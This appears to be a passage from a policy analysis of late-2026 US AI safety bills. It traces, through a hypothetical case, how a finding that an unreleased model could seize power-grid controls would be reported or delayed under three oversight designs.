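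Dario Amodei went further in an essay on 30 November, proposing five principles for legislation, including evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would carry out compulsory tests, and the government could block training as well as release, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wants states to be free to set stricter rules, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws. Casar dismissed the essay, saying "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

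Since the November elections, members of Congress have mostly published plans for bills. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It includes civil penalties, outside checks and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They didn't say in the announcement which official would hold that authority, and the choice matters a great deal for keeping it away from officials who promote AI. On the same day, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep stronger laws. Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month.

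Any law that weakened the president's control would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

### A dangerous model that the Pentagon wants

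Suppose a test in March finds that an unreleased model can take control of the equipment that runs a regional power grid, with no expert help. The developer plans to release the model to the public in May. The Pentagon wants it sooner, and the finding may increase its interest because its cyber units could use that ability against an enemy. The Pentagon also has a legitimate reason to keep the details secret.

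**A testing centre inside Commerce.** The tester reports a finding to the centre's director, who tells the commerce secretary. The director, the secretary or the president can refuse to release the finding or delay it by ordering more tests, and the Pentagon can ask them to delay it. If the law sets a deadline for the evaluation, a delay past that deadline allows the developer to release the model in May without a result. Congress can ask questions more easily if the centre is established by statute, but it has to know that there is something to ask about. The tester could go to the department's inspector general or to a member of Congress, at some risk to their own career.

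**Private evaluators under Anthropic's draft.** An outside evaluator discovers the danger and, if it is imminent, has 72 hours to report it to Commerce. The developer can't lawfully stop the report. But it may argue that the danger isn't imminent because the model hasn't been released, and an evaluator who hopes to be rehired may accept that argument. Commerce can then do nothing or ask a judge to halt the model. The Pentagon can't block the report, but it can lobby Commerce, and if Commerce gives in, no other federal agency is allowed to suspend the model. The draft would also require the developer to publish a report on each new model, so the public might learn of the danger from the company before hearing from the government.

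**An independent board must publish a summary.** The five-member board described earlier runs the test. Its staff send the full finding to the developer, Commerce, the Pentagon and the relevant committees of Congress at once. A summary without the method becomes public after 60 days, in May, unless four members vote to withhold it. To block publication, the Pentagon would therefore have to persuade members of both parties. The developer can delay the test by refusing access, unless the board can compel cooperation. The president could try to classify even the summary, but the committees would already have the finding and could ask him why.

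The board couldn't stop the release, so an official who answered to the president would still have to decide whether to allow it. That official might reasonably let the Pentagon use the model on a closed network and forbid the developer to sell it to the public. If the official allowed the public release instead, people who run power grids would at least know they needed to prepare.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply at this stage. It covers systems that a company already offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after the model was in use and something had gone wrong outside a test.
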